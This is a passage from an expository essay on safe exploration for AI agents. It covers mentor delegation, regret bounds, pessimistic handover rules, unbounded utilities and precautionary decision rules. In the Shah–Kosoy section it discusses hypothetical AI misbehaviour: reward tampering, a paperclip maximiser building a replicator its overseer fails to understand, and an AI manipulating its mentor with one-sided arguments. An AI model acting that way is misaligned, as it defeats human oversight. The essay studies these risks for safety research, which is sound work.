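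These rates don't show how much risk the agent may take at a given γ. If the cutoff were exactly the fourth root of 1−γ, it would be 10% at a horizon of 10,000 steps. A robot with that horizon could ignore a 9% chance that a track is a trap, even though it refuses the one-off shortcut past the ditch at any risk above 0.0025%. The cutoff is the same however much the agent could gain, because Kosoy chose it so that a guarantee would hold in every environment on the list. The regret limit also grows at least as fast as N to the power 1.5, and the designer has to choose γ in advance.

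### A mentor who can make fatal mistakes

An earlier version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, does not assume that the mentor never enters a trap. The agent also doesn't know the reward function, so it must infer what is worth doing from the mentor's choices. The mentor is a "soft maximiser", who may take any action, but the probability of taking an action falls exponentially with the normalised utility that action loses. Here, the mentor's sharpness, s, means the steepness of this decline.

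Kosoy illustrates this with three actions. One leads to ruin. The other two change nothing, but one earns 0 and the other earns 1. The agent doesn't know which is which, so there are six possible environments. With an effective horizon of t steps, ruin loses all the utility, and the mentor chooses it with probability roughly e^(−s). Choosing the action that earns 0 for one step loses only 1/t, so the mentor picks the best action only e^(s/t) times as often as that one.

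The theorem requires s to grow faster than t^(2/3). At exactly that rate, the mentor's chance of ruin is already below one in 10⁴³ per delegated step for a horizon of 1,000 steps. Its preference for the best action over idling, however, is so slight that the agent has to watch for a long time to notice it:

| Horizon t | How often the mentor picks the best action | Delegations needed to identify it with 98% confidence | Share of the horizon |
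|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.5% | 1,600 | more than all of it |
| 1 million | 50.25% | 160,000 | 16% |
| 1 billion | 50.025% | 16 million | 1.6% |

The number of delegations grows like t^(2/3), so delegations take up a smaller share of a longer horizon. The mentor alone earns barely more than half of the possible reward, but after the delegations the agent copies the mentor's favourite action on every step, so it earns almost all of the possible reward if the horizon is long enough.

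In other environments, the agent delegates unless it knows of an action whose expected loss is below 1/(s·t^(1/3)). If s is t^(2/3), this threshold equals 1/t, the value of one step at full reward. The agent would then accept up to a 1/t chance of complete ruin without asking. Because it would do so at every step, its total risk over the horizon wouldn't vanish, as with the repeated shortcut.

A reader's comment under the post shows how a sharper mentor solves this. Over the whole horizon, the steps the agent takes alone lose at most about t × 1/(s·t^(1/3)), or t^(2/3)/s. There are at most about t^(2/3) delegated steps, and each loses about 1/s, so their total loss has the same bound. Both bounds go to zero only if s grows faster than t^(2/3). For any given horizon, the agent and the mentor both still have a small chance of entering a trap.

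### When waiting is dangerous

Kosoy's 2019 paper assumes a mentor who may waste time but never loses long-run value. If landslides already threaten the robot, though, wasting time loses long-run value, because every extra trip is another chance to be buried. To meet the assumption, the mentor would have to know the best way to stop the landslides, and then the robot would add little.

Kosoy had already covered this case in 2017 with a version that has dangerous states, in which a catastrophe can strike at any step, and safe states, which the agent reaches by removing the danger. The mentor has to avoid losing long-run value only in the safe states. In the dangerous ones, the mentor may lose some at every step, at about the hazard rate d. Let m be the average number of steps the best policy needs to reach safety, and H the effective horizon. If the catastrophe usually strikes well within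 the horizon, and m is much shorter than H, regret is at most of order

d · m^(1/4) · H^(3/4)

The formula comes from converting lost utility into lost time. Without the hazard, learning would reduce the agent's normalised utility by about (m/H)^(1/4). Multiplying this loss by H gives the equivalent delay, about m^(1/4)·H^(3/4) steps, and each step carries a probability d of catastrophe.

A longer horizon weakens this guarantee but strengthens Kosoy's other two. An agent with a long horizon can spend many steps on learning and lose little normalised utility, but the landslides come just as often. For the regret limit to shrink, the hazard rate has to fall faster than H^(3/4) rises.

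In Kosoy's example, the agent reaches safety by confirming the right code of n binary digits. It can add a digit, delete the last one or, once there are n digits, confirm the code. Confirming a wrong code causes the catastrophe, which can also happen on its own at any step. The mentor recognises the right code when it is entered but enters digits at random, so the mentor alone would take on the order of 2ⁿ steps to find it. The agent knows that the code is one of a fixed number of candidates, so it can enter a candidate and let the mentor decide whether to confirm it.

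Kosoy sets the hazard rate in proportion to 1/n⁵ and the horizon in proportion to n⁶. As n grows, the mentor's chance of catastrophe when working alone approaches 1. The agent's chance is at most of order n^(−1/4), and with the best policy it would be of order n^(−4). If the constants are 1 and n is 30, the catastrophe occurs about once every 24 million steps, while the mentor needs about a billion steps to find the code.

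This proves that an agent can be much safer than the mentor it relies on. But the limit on the agent's own risk is loose. It is 43% for n = 30 and doesn't fall to 10% until n reaches 10,000. The agent's advantage also comes entirely from the short list of candidates it is given in the example.

### Worlds where no state comes up twice

A robot outdoors never sees exactly the same scene twice, so it has to apply what it learned from the mentor in one state to similar states. This requires an assumption that Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call local generalisation. Under this assumption, if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar state, the extra chance of catastrophe is at most a constant times the distance between the two states. For example, spots of 3 and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer.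 But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the measure of distance has to treat the two spots as far apart.

Even with this assumption, an agent that rarely asks for help isn't safe in general. In the worst case, if the share of steps it delegates goes to zero, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor could avoid with certainty. To rule this out, the paper assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples.

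Its successor, by Plaut and colleagues, also guarantees high reward. The proof starts from a standard algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's actions when it sees the right answer after every step, and it extends this algorithm in three stages:

- The agent asks for the right answer only at random times. It still learns to predict the mentor, but more slowly.
- Before it acts on a prediction, the agent looks for the most similar state in which it asked for help because the scene was unfamiliar and the mentor took the predicted action. If even that state is too far away, it asks again. This keeps the total probability of catastrophe close to the mentor's.
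- The last stage leaves the algorithm unchanged and proves that its reward is also close to the mentor's. The agent never uses its rewards, so its behaviour doesn't depend on which outcomes count as catastrophes. The safety guarantee therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation. With suitable definitions, this means that the agent visits any given set of states about as often as the mentor would, and so it earns about as much.

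The result has no discount factor. The horizon is a fixed number of steps T, and all of them count equally. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, both the regret and the number of requests for help grow roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), slightly slower than T itself. With the constants set to 1, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Growth of requests with the horizon | Requests at a horizon of 1 million steps |
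|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, finite list of hypotheses | power 1/4 | 32 |
| *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | power 2/3 | 10,000 |
| Plaut and colleagues, 1 number per state | power 3/4 | 32,000 |
| Plaut and colleagues, 10 numbers per state | power 21/22 | 530,000 |

The real constants can be much larger, as in the three-action example, where the constant was 16. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and the last row shows one reason. With ten numbers per state, the agent asks at more than half of its steps, and the horizon would have to be about 10²² steps before this share fell to 10%. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers. The algorithm also has to measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one.

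Kosoy's agent asks much less often because it starts with more knowledge. It has a finite list of possible environments that includes the true one, and there are only finitely many states. It can also do much better than its mentor, since its regret is measured against the best possible policy. The agent of Plaut and colleagues starts with no knowledge of the environment and is guaranteed only to match its mentor. It would learn to do nothing if its mentor did nothing, whereas Kosoy's agent would be left waiting.

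This many requests would take up a lot of people's time. *Learning When Not to Learn* argues that it may be impractical to give every AI system a human supervisor as more systems come into use, which is why its agent can only act or abstain.

### Asking when the outlook is poor

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use the agent's own forecast to decide when a mentor takes over. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent is built to treat rewards as low as −L as possible, which makes it pessimistic about anything new. When the highest normalised utility it can expect falls to −1 or below, the mentor chooses the next action.

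If the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L forever from the next step on, it can expect at most 1 − (L+1)q. A mentor therefore takes over whenever q is at least 2/(L+1). With L = 100, this threshold is about 2%, whatever the value of γ. The agent can still take smaller risks of immediate ruin, but the designer can now lower the threshold by raising L, without changing γ.

The discount factor still affects how often the agent needs help. Over its whole life, the expected number of these safety handovers is at most

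L/(1−γ) · ln(1/w)

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true environment. With L = 100 and w = 0.001, the limit is about 69,000 steps at γ = 0.99 and ten times as many at 0.999.

The agent also follows a mentor for stretches that begin at random times, to learn from it. Over time, these stretches become rarer but slowly longer. In the schedule Ebtekar and Cohen use in their proof, each stretch lasts about 2.3 effective horizons at step one million and 4.6 at step one trillion. With γ = 0.99, a mentor is still in control about 70% of the time at step one million and about 4% of the time at step one trillion. Learning from mentors this way lets the agent eventually do at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step.

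The safety guarantee covers any event that a short computer program can recognise. If L is large enough, the agent never causes such an event before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit in the program's length doubles both the L required and the limit on handovers. The rule applies equally to good and bad events, so it also blocks harmless achievements that the mentors aren't capable of.

No computer can run this agent exactly. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) gives a condition under which a learned approximation makes the same decision about handing over. Over a fixed horizon, the decisions match if the exact forecast is further from the threshold than L+1 times the prediction error, plus any planning error. With L = 100 and a forecast half a unit above the threshold, this requires a prediction error below about 0.5%. The allowed error shrinks as L grows, so a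 more cautious agent needs a more accurate model.

### Does the mentor understand the plan?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether traps were the right thing to worry about. He thought an AI system was extremely unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and he worried much more about a system that works against people and causes one on purpose.

Kosoy replied that most deliberate catastrophes also come from ignorance. For instance, an agent that tampers with its own reward signal has a wrong model of which states make the signal meaningless. The designer can have the agent treat such states as traps with zero reward, and it will then avoid them as long as the mentor does. Kosoy's other example was a hypothesis that behaves like a hostile agent, predicting correctly for a long time and then making a false prediction that would lead the agent into disaster.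 When the false hypothesis makes that prediction, it disagrees with the true one about what is safe, so the agent delegates to the mentor, whose choice is evidence against the false hypothesis.

Shah agreed that the agent should stay out of such states, but thought the main difficulty was having the right hypotheses. Kosoy didn't think this made safety harder than capability, because a system clever enough to threaten humanity must already model people in detail, so modelling the mentor adds little. Shah still expected many more hypotheses to lead to capable behaviour than to behaviour that is both capable and safe. In the 2019 algorithm, the true hypothesis has to be on the list from the start, and the guarantee weakens as the list grows. Kosoy's answer therefore needs a way of listing hypotheses that includes the true one without making the list enormous.

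Shah's other objection concerned plans the mentor doesn't understand. Suppose an AI system whose goal is to make paperclips builds a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips, and the mentor sees only a complicated gadget. Kosoy replied that a mentor wouldn't do strange and complicated things without understanding them, so the AI system couldn't either. Before acting on any complicated plan, the mentor would write down the reasoning behind it in a kind of diary. The AI system would have to do the same, with explanations the mentor could have written. Kosoy conceded that this wasn't enough to prevent manipulation, because the system could give every argument for a plan and none against it.

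Much of this disagreement depends on the theorem's strong assumption that the mentor acts safely in every state, including states that only the agent would bring about. A mentor who would press the last button on a machine someone else had built, without knowing what the button does, doesn't meet this condition. The agent's check would then approve pressing the button, because the mentor might press it.

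Shah also asked whether delegation was any safer than having a person review everything the AI system does, or just less work. Kosoy answered that the current version was more or less a form of review that takes less work, provided that the reviewer was conservative enough to reject the gadget.

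## What changes when losses have no limit

So far, the agent's loss from ruin has been limited, so it would accept a small enough chance of ruin for some gain. An obvious remedy is to remove the limit, so that a bad enough outcome can outweigh any gain. Economists and philosophers have worked out many of the consequences, mostly in debates about climate change and very unlikely events. Removing the limit can make an agent far more cautious, but it can also make it gamble recklessly or leave it unable to compare its options.

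### The continuity axiom

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions must choose as if it were maximising expected utility. One condition, the continuity axiom, applies when the agent prefers outcome A to B and B to C. It requires some probability p, above 0 and below 1, at which the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. Together with the other conditions, this means that the agent prefers the gamble whenever the probability of C is below p.

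Now let C be ruin, B an ordinary life and A a slightly better one. The axiom commits the agent to accepting some chance of ruin for the improvement, however slight the improvement and however bad the ruin. In terms of utilities, the threshold is

p* = (u(A) − u(B)) / (u(A) − u(C))

With the permanent upgrade's utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0, this gives the same 20% as before. The axiom involves neither discounting nor a limit on rewards. If C gets worse, p* shrinks but stays above zero as long as C's utility is finite.

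If utility is bounded, a single probability threshold works for every disaster. Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, proves that if an agent with bounded utility prefers one option to another, there is some probability ε such that changing the outcomes of events less likely than ε cannot reverse the preference. When utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the better option's expected utility is higher by δ, any ε below δ/2 works, because such changes can lower the better option's expected utility by at most ε and raise the other's by at most ε. At γ = 0.99, a one-off shortcut with no ditch is better than the usual route by 0.002, so the robot can ignore any events with a total probability below 0.1%, whatever they are. If utility is unbounded, each disaster still has its own threshold, but no single threshold works for all of them.

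### Adding up rewards without discounting

Without discounting, utility can have no limit even if every reward lies between 0 and 1, because the loss from ruin grows with the number of trips left. The highest risk of ruin the robot will accept for the one-off shortcut is one in 4,000 with a thousand trips left, one in 4 million with a million left, and zero if the run never ends.

The signs of the rewards determine whether utility loses its upper or lower limit. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total can grow forever but never falls below 0, so utility has no upper limit. With rewards between −1 and 0, as when an agent receives only penalties, utility can fall forever but never rises above 0.

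An expected total can be infinite even if every run ends. Suppose the robot lasts 2ⁿ trips with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each possible lifetime adds one trip to the average, and there are infinitely many possible lifetimes, so the average is infinite. This is the St. Petersburg paradox, a gambling puzzle from the 18th century. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) cites a 1934 proof by Karl Menger that every unbounded utility function allows some version of it. Any actual lifetime is finite, so an agent that values the gamble at infinity would always give something up to exchange its result for a new draw, no matter how long a lifetime it drew.

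### Losses without a floor

If losses have no limit, a risk with any probability above zero can outweigh a given benefit, provided the possible loss is large enough. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2007 with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if the agent refuses. That number is far too large to write out in digits. An agent that counts every death equally should pay unless the chance that the threat is real is less than roughly one in 3↑↑↑↑3.

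Doubting the stranger doesn't solve the problem, because adding one more arrow to the notation makes the number vastly larger but the story barely less believable. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability of being in a position to decide the fate of N people should fall roughly in proportion to 1/N. That would offset the growing number of people threatened, but the agent would then have to disbelieve even strong evidence that it was in such a position.

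The mugging does not work on the discounted robot. At γ = 0.99, giving up one trip's reward lowers its normalised utility by 0.008, and the largest loss a stranger can threaten is about 0.79. The robot therefore ignores any threat it thinks is less than about 1% likely to be real.

If the worst outcome is infinitely bad, a route with a one-in-a-billion chance of it and a route with a 50% chance both have an expected utility of minus infinity. The agent then has no reason to choose the safer route, even though the infinite loss was meant to make it careful. The same can happen when every loss is finite but the possible losses grow as fast as their probabilities shrink.

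Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that if an agent, like AIXI, gives some probability to every computable environment, a computable utility function gives it well-defined expected utilities only if the function is bounded. Such an agent gives a program of n bits a probability of about 1/2ⁿ. But the largest numbers that n-bit programs can output grow faster than any computable function of n. If utility is unbounded, multiplying the probabilities by the utilities therefore gives terms that don't shrink, and every action, including doing nothing, has an undefined value.

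### Gains without a ceiling

Suppose the robot doesn't discount and finds a machine that triples its remaining number of trips with probability one half and otherwise destroys the robot. Each use multiplies its expected total reward by 1.5, so it keeps using the machine. After 20 uses, its expected total is more than 3,000 times the original, but its chance of survival is less than one in a million. Ruin has a finite utility of 0 here, and the robot accepts near-certain ruin because the possible gain has no limit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the mugging uses the same mechanism, with a mugger who promises a vast number of happy days in exchange for a wallet.

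Philosophers call this willingness to stake everything on tiny chances fanaticism. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2024) shows that avoiding it has unwelcome consequences. In the paper's example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability another 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 trades the person has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

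Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it approves every trade and the final result. A theory that refuses at some point is timid, because it gives up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A third kind of theory approves each trade but still prefers the first ticket to the last. These preferences are non-transitive, and someone who has them might pay to get the first ticket back and then start trading again.

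Bounded, discounted agents are timid. One that discounts happy years at γ = 0.99 makes the first three trades, up to a ticket for 1,000 years. It refuses the fourth, for 10,000 years, because almost all of its discount weight already lies within the first 1,000. It would refuse even a billion years at the same odds. An agent that ignores all probabilities below some cutoff, such as one in 10³⁰, is also timid. It would refuse any prize, however large, if a tiny increase in risk pushed the chance of winning below the cutoff.

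Timidity helps an agent worried about ruin because it limits what anyone can offer in exchange for the agent's future. But it also makes the agent treat prizes beyond its horizon as nearly worthless, even when they are enormous. The results of Jones's model of AI and extinction also depend heavily on whether the utility of consumption has a ceiling.

### The dismal theorem

The best-known argument about unlimited losses comes from climate economics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) considers how much consumption people should give up now to have one more certain unit in the future. This amount is the discount factor γ times the average value of an extra unit in the future, divided by the value of an extra unit now. His "dismal theorem" gives conditions under which this amount has no limit.

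The argument begins with the probabilities of extreme outcomes. A distribution has a thin tail if these probabilities fall exponentially or faster, as in a bell curve, and a fat tail if they fall only like a power. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fits one distribution of each kind to estimates of the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C, but they disagree greatly about the extremes:

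| Warming of at least | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 1 in 3.3 billion |

Weitzman argues that fat tails arise when people have to learn how variable something is. If consumption growth follows a bell curve with an unknown spread, an analyst has to estimate the spread from past observations and average over its possible values. The resulting distribution looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has a fat tail. More data make the tail thinner, but it remains a power law with any finite amount of data.

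Weitzman's argument also depends on how much an extra unit of consumption is worth to people who have almost nothing. He uses a standard utility function with constant relative risk aversion, set at 2 in his examples. An extra unit is then worth 100 times as much at a tenth of today's consumption as it is today, and 10,000 times as much at a hundredth. This value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

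If future consumption is e⁻ˣ, a larger x means a deeper collapse. The value of an extra unit of consumption grows like e²ˣ, while the probability of a collapse that deep falls only like a power of x. The value grows faster than the probability falls, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite. Lowering γ doesn't make it finite, because any positive number times infinity is infinite.

Weitzman avoids a literal infinity by adding a floor to consumption, which depends on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation's end. If they value survival at 100 times current consumption per head, the floor is about 1% of today's level, and at 1,000 times it is about 0.1%. Strictly, the theorem is that the amount people should give up grows without limit as this valuation does. A cost-benefit analysis can therefore depend more on the valuation, which nobody knows, than on the discount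 rate.

### Replies from economists

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects to a utility function that makes zero consumption infinitely bad. Suppose deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion. Under that function, the world should spend the money whether the chance of an impact is one in 10¹⁰, one in 10²⁰ or one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic and proposes treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

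He also points out that a fat tail isn't enough, because the probability of a collapse has to fall slowly relative to the rise in the value of an extra unit. He measured this using falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, including Liberia's 89% loss between 1984 and 1994. Taking a tail exponent of 3, he concluded that the theorem would need a risk aversion of at least 4. But his estimated exponents describe the probability of falling below a given level, so an exponent of 3 requires a risk aversion of at least 3, not 4. For collapses of more than 70%, he estimates an exponent of only about 2.4, with a standard error of at least 0.75. This is too close to Weitzman's risk aversion of 2 for the data to settle whether the theorem applies.

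Weitzman had already replied to an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), arguing that Nordhaus's own climate model uses the same kind of utility function, so its results are also in doubt if that function can't handle extremes. In the 2011 article, Weitzman adds that capping the loss replaces infinity with a large number that depends on the details of the cap. He gives a rough example in which people value their lives at 200 years of income and face a one-in-20 chance of warming that ends humanity. Each person should then be willing to pay about ten years' income to avoid that risk, before adjusting for how far in the future the warming is or for the difference between one death and everyone's.

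Millner finds that most objections to the theorem fail once its assumptions are more realistic. For example, even if the first unit saved has infinite value, people shouldn't necessarily save everything, since the value falls as they save more. But this assumes that they can pass consumption on with certainty, which a climate catastrophe might prevent. Even if warming has a physical limit, the value can still be infinite if consumption reaches zero at some possible temperature.

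Millner accepts the objection to the utility function and shows that a smooth utility function that stays finite at zero consumption removes the infinity. He then uses Chichilnisky's proof to argue that a bound of any size makes policy choices independent of very unlikely outcomes. But the size of the bound still matters, because the probability that an agent can safely ignore is inversely proportional to it. If the worst outcome becomes a billion times worse, that probability becomes a billion times smaller, just as with a large finite penalty.

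Society's total utility may also have no lower bound even when each person's utility has one. In Millner's example, the individual bound is much lower for people who are very averse to risk, and there is no limit to how averse someone might be. Under some distributions of risk aversion, total utility is infinitely negative even at a positive level of consumption. The preferences of a vanishingly small group of extremely risk-averse people then determine what everyone should do.

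Buchholz and Schymura (2010), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Tyranny of Catastrophic Risks*, argue that expected utility fails whichever utility function one chooses. At plausible levels of risk aversion, a catastrophe can dominate the evaluation even if its probability is negligible. At low levels, its influence disappears as its probability goes to zero, which they also find ethically unacceptable. For example, under expected utility, people with a risk aversion of 2 should give up almost everything to remove a one-in-a-million risk of losing all consumption, while people with a risk aversion of one half should give up about two millionths of their consumption.

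The second answer isn't obviously wrong. Giving up less utility to prevent a smaller risk seems reasonable if the utility function correctly describes the size of the loss. But this puts a firm limit on how much an expected-utility maximiser can give up to prevent a catastrophe. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, calculate this limit as a share of utility, and it falls in proportion to the catastrophe's probability. For the robot, removing a 0.1% chance of immediate ruin is worth at most 0.1% of its expected utility.

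### Putting safety first

Another approach is to give up the continuity axiom. Under lexical priority, an agent first compares the probabilities of ruin and considers reward only when they are equal. Its acceptance threshold is zero for every gain and every γ. Unlike an agent with infinite losses, it can also tell a one-in-a-billion risk of ruin from a 50% risk. Nangue Tasse and colleagues use the same first step when they define a safe policy as one with the lowest achievable probability of ruin.

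The drawback is that reward matters only when options are exactly equally risky, which is rare. If staying in the depot is safer than any trip by one in a trillion, the robot never leaves. Any small errors in its risk estimates determine what it does. It would also pay for Nordhaus's asteroid defence however unlikely a strike was, since no amount of money can make up for even the slightest increase in risk.

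Lexical priority can also fail in the opposite direction. If landslides threaten the robot on every trip and nothing can stop them, it is certain to be ruined eventually whatever it does. All its options have the same probability of ruin, so it takes the shortcut past the ditch for the extra reward. Counting only ruin before some deadline breaks the tie, but then ruin the day after the deadline doesn't count.

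A milder version gives safety priority only when the risk exceeds a tolerance, like the limits in constrained decision processes. This is practical, but it again allows some probability of ruin, now set by the designer.

### A separate term for rare catastrophes

Chichilnisky regards the neglect of rare events as a defect of expected utility, and proposes three axioms to replace the usual ones. The first requires an option's score to depend linearly and continuously on the utilities of its outcomes (this is a different condition from von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom). The second rules out scores that ignore all sufficiently rare events, and the third rules out scores that ignore frequent ones. She proves that every score that meets these axioms has the form

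W = λ × (expected utility) + (1−λ) × (tail term)

where λ lies between 0 and 1. The tail term depends only on what happens in the most remote possibilities.

Suppose the possible states of the world are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and state s has probability 1/2ˢ. A safe plan gives utility 0.8 in every state. A risky plan gives 1 in the first 20 states and 0 in the rest, which have a total probability of about one in a million. The risky plan has the higher expected utility. But if the tail term is the value that utility approaches as s grows, it is 0.8 for the safe plan and 0 for the risky one. With λ = 0.5, the safe plan scores 0.8 and the risky one about 0.5.

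Moving the start of the catastrophe from state 21 to state 1,001 reduces its probability to less than one in 10³⁰⁰, but the risky plan's score hardly changes. The agent refuses the gamble no matter how unlikely the catastrophe becomes. With λ above 0.8, it would accept the gamble once the catastrophe was unlikely enough. The axioms don't determine what λ should be.

The tail term also gives no protection in simpler problems. A single trip past the ditch has only two outcomes, an accident or a safe return. The tail term is zero when there are finitely many states, so the robot's threshold doesn't change. Chichilnisky's practical example is an electricity company that wants to maximise its expected output while minimising the probability of a blackout. But if the company adds these aims together with fixed weights, it is maximising ordinary expected utility with a penalty for blackouts. Chichilnisky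 proves that such a score is insensitive to sufficiently unlikely events.

The tail term would also be difficult to use in an algorithm. If utility doesn't approach a single value in the remote states, the axioms allow many tail terms and don't specify how to calculate one. Chichilnisky lists further open problems, including how to define risk aversion for these scores and how to find the plan that maximises them, since the standard methods of optimisation over time no longer apply.

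## Precautionary rules for irreversible choices

The precautionary principle is the best-known public policy response to uncertain and irreversible harm. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This agreement doesn't specify how much to give up to avoid a risk of a given size. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* surveys many attempts to turn the idea into a usable rule, including some that work within expected utility theory and others that reject it.

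### The value of waiting to find out

One economic argument for caution does not depend on unlimited losses or risk aversion. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) makes this argument about developing natural areas, and Claude Henry made it independently the same year.

Suppose a landowner can clear a forest now, which pays 1 immediately and 4 next year, or wait a year to learn whether the standing forest is worth 0 or 10, with equal chance. Clearing then still pays 4, so an owner who waits will keep a forest worth 10 and clear one worth 0, which gives 7 on average. With a discount factor of γ per year, clearing now is worth 1 + 4γ and waiting is worth 7γ. Waiting is better when γ is above 1/3, so only a very impatient owner clears the forest at once.

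For an owner who will never learn the forest's value, clearing is worth 1 + 4γ and keeping is worth 5γ, so the owner clears it at every γ below 1. The chance to learn raises the value of keeping the forest from 5γ to 7γ. This increase is the quasi-option value, which is 1.8 at γ = 0.9. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes it from the option value used in investment theory, which measures the whole advantage of preserving over clearing when learning is possible. At the same γ, that option value is 6.3 minus 4.6, or 1.7. It is 0.1 lower than the quasi-option value because preserving the forest without learning is worth 0.1 less than clearing it.

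The OECD names three ingredients of quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn. If the owner could restore a cleared forest for free, clearing it now would be worth 1 + 7γ and would be the best choice at every γ. What the owner learns must also be able to change the decision. If the forest would turn out to be worth either 4.5 or 5.5, the owner would keep it in both cases, so waiting to find out would add no value.

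Discounting limits how long an agent will wait. If the answer and the later payoffs arrive after D steps, waiting is better only when γᴰ is above 1/3. An agent with γ = 0.99 will wait for an answer up to 109 steps away, and one with γ = 0.999 for an answer up to 1,098 steps away. Both figures are slightly more than one effective horizon.

The prospect of good news also makes the robot at the ditch more careful. Suppose a survey tomorrow has an even chance of finding a road that gives a reward of 1 instead of 0.8 on every later trip. The robot's future trips are now worth 0.9 each on average. Because it has more to lose, its risk threshold for the one-off shortcut falls from 0.25% to 0.22% at γ = 0.99, but it still accepts some risk.

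### When better science justifies more care

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, show that expecting to learn more is often not a reason to be more careful today. In their model, people consume a good in two periods, and it may turn out to be toxic. Any damage comes in the second period and grows with the amount of the good that has built up. Gollier, Jullien and Treich compare two societies that face the same risk, only one of which will get better information before the second period.

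The better-informed society can adjust once the news arrives, so it expects to be better off later and has a reason to be less cautious now. But it will also consume more if the news is good, which exposes it to larger swings. This gives it a reason to consume less now and keep a reserve.

Larry Epstein's general test from 1980 implies that, in this model, better information should reduce consumption today if and only if it raises the expected future loss from consuming one more unit today. Gollier and colleagues turn this into a condition on the utility function. Information justifies more caution only if people's "prudence", which measures how strongly they save against future risks, is more than twice their risk aversion. The condition is also sufficient for small risks and for risks with only two possible levels of harm.

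With constant relative risk aversion, the condition holds only when risk aversion is below 1. At the value of 2 that Weitzman used for climate change, the prospect of better science is a reason to consume more now, at least if people can undo the build-up later. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of risk aversion from 0.1 to 100, so the data don't settle which way the effect goes.

Irreversibility here means that people can't remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. Adding this constraint strengthens the case for caution when the condition on prudence holds. In a numerical example with a square-root utility function, moving from no information to the most informative signal cuts today's consumption from 10 to 4 without irreversibility, and to below 2 with it. With a risk-aversion parameter of 2, the two effects work in opposite directions, and a little more information can raise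 or lower consumption.

Precautions can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues cite a model by Charles Kolstad in which society can't quickly scrap pollution controls that prove unnecessary. In that model, the prospect of learning more is a reason not to act early. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich say that the advice to preserve more flexibility under greater uncertainty has a "weak economic basis" because of such competing effects.

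### Judging options by their worst case

Quasi-option value requires probabilities, which regulators often don't have. The maximin rule doesn't need them, because it chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. Its weakness is that it ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is. In the encyclopedia's example, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, even if the second has only a 1% chance of yielding 5.

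*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two ways to defend such rules. One is that people who can't assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is that worse scenarios deserve extra attention even when their probabilities are known. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's version relies mainly on the first. In 2006, drawing on John Rawls, he proposed using maximin only when four conditions hold:

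- Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities.
- The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. The robot at the ditch meets only the last of his conditions. The probability of an accident is known, every extra unit of reward counts equally, and nothing on the reward scale marks the ditch as unacceptable rather than merely worth 0. A designer who wants the robot to follow Gardiner's rule would have to specify that the ditch is unacceptable. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the search for a single rule and argues that a few practices from navigation better match people's intuitions about precaution.

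Greg Bognar objects that Gardiner's rule is redundant. He argues that where the rule applies, people could reach the same decision by treating all scenarios as equally likely and maximising expected utility. This holds for the robot if the only two scenarios are ruin and safety, since it refuses a 50% risk of ruin at γ = 0.99. But the decision depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, because the robot accepts the gamble if there are one ruinous scenario and 396 safe ones. The encyclopedia replies to Bognar that equal probabilities only create an illusion of control.

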